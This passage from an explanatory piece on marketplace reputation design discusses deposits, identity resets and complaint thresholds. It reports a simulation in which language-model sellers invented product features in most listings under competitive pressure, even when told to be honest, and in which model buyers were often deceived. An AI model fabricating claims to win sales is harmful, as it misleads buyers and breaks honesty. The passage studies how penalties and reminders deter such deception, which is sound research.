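A platform can also demand a deposit. In the $1,000 example, suppose the impatient agent must deposit $200, which it loses if it steals. Theft then brings in only $500. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 3% per period, honesty is worth 54/0.1 = $540, so the agent stays honest. But Gatta and colleagues show that larger deposits can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because each customer becomes less profitable. Someone also has to confirm the theft before taking the deposit, which again requires reliable reports.

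Reports matter more when a thief keeps its old name. In that case, a complaint may only slightly lower an average rating built up over years. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, forcing thieves to start again under a new identity generally made theft worthwhile in fewer situations than letting them keep an old identity with a damaged reputation.

### When complaints look like mistakes

Complaints can also fail to deter misconduct because too many of them are wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote competing product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. Language models acting as buyers, given an honest listing and a version with invented features, chose the false one about 80% of the time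 or more.

The platform in this simulation receives only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Lowering a seller's rating for every complaint therefore hurts honest sellers too. Under one strong penalty, they kept only 91% of their sales. They kept all their sales under Yang and colleagues' own rule, which ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the rate at which honest sellers receive mistaken complaints.

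The threshold also gives dishonest sellers some room. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform ignores complaint rates up to one and a half times that, or 7.5%. If a share *p* of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead a share *f* of its buyers without penalty, where

0.05 + *f*(*p* − 0.05) = 0.075.

The table shows how *f* changes with the complaint rates.

| Misled buyers who complain | Satisfied buyers who complain | Complaint rate the platform ignores | Buyers a seller can mislead without penalty |
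|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues treat complaining as a fixed probability, not a decision, so their simulation has no free-riding. But the first three rows suggest that as more misled buyers left the complaining to others, sellers could mislead more people, until the penalty would no longer deter them.

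The last row shows what might happen if agents filed complaints automatically. True and mistaken complaints both double, so the platform has to double its threshold, and a seller can mislead as many buyers as before. More complaints would reduce random error, but they would deter more fabrication only if true complaints increased by a larger proportion than mistaken ones.

Sellers also have to respond to the penalty. In the simulation, a falling rating alone barely changed what the models wrote. They invented far fewer features when each fall also triggered a note to reconsider anything that might have hurt their reputation or sales. With a lasting reminder of this lesson, fabrication fell by 57 to 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 to 34 points in the other two. Sellers that kept inventing features still did less harm under the penalty, because their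 lower ratings brought them fewer customers.
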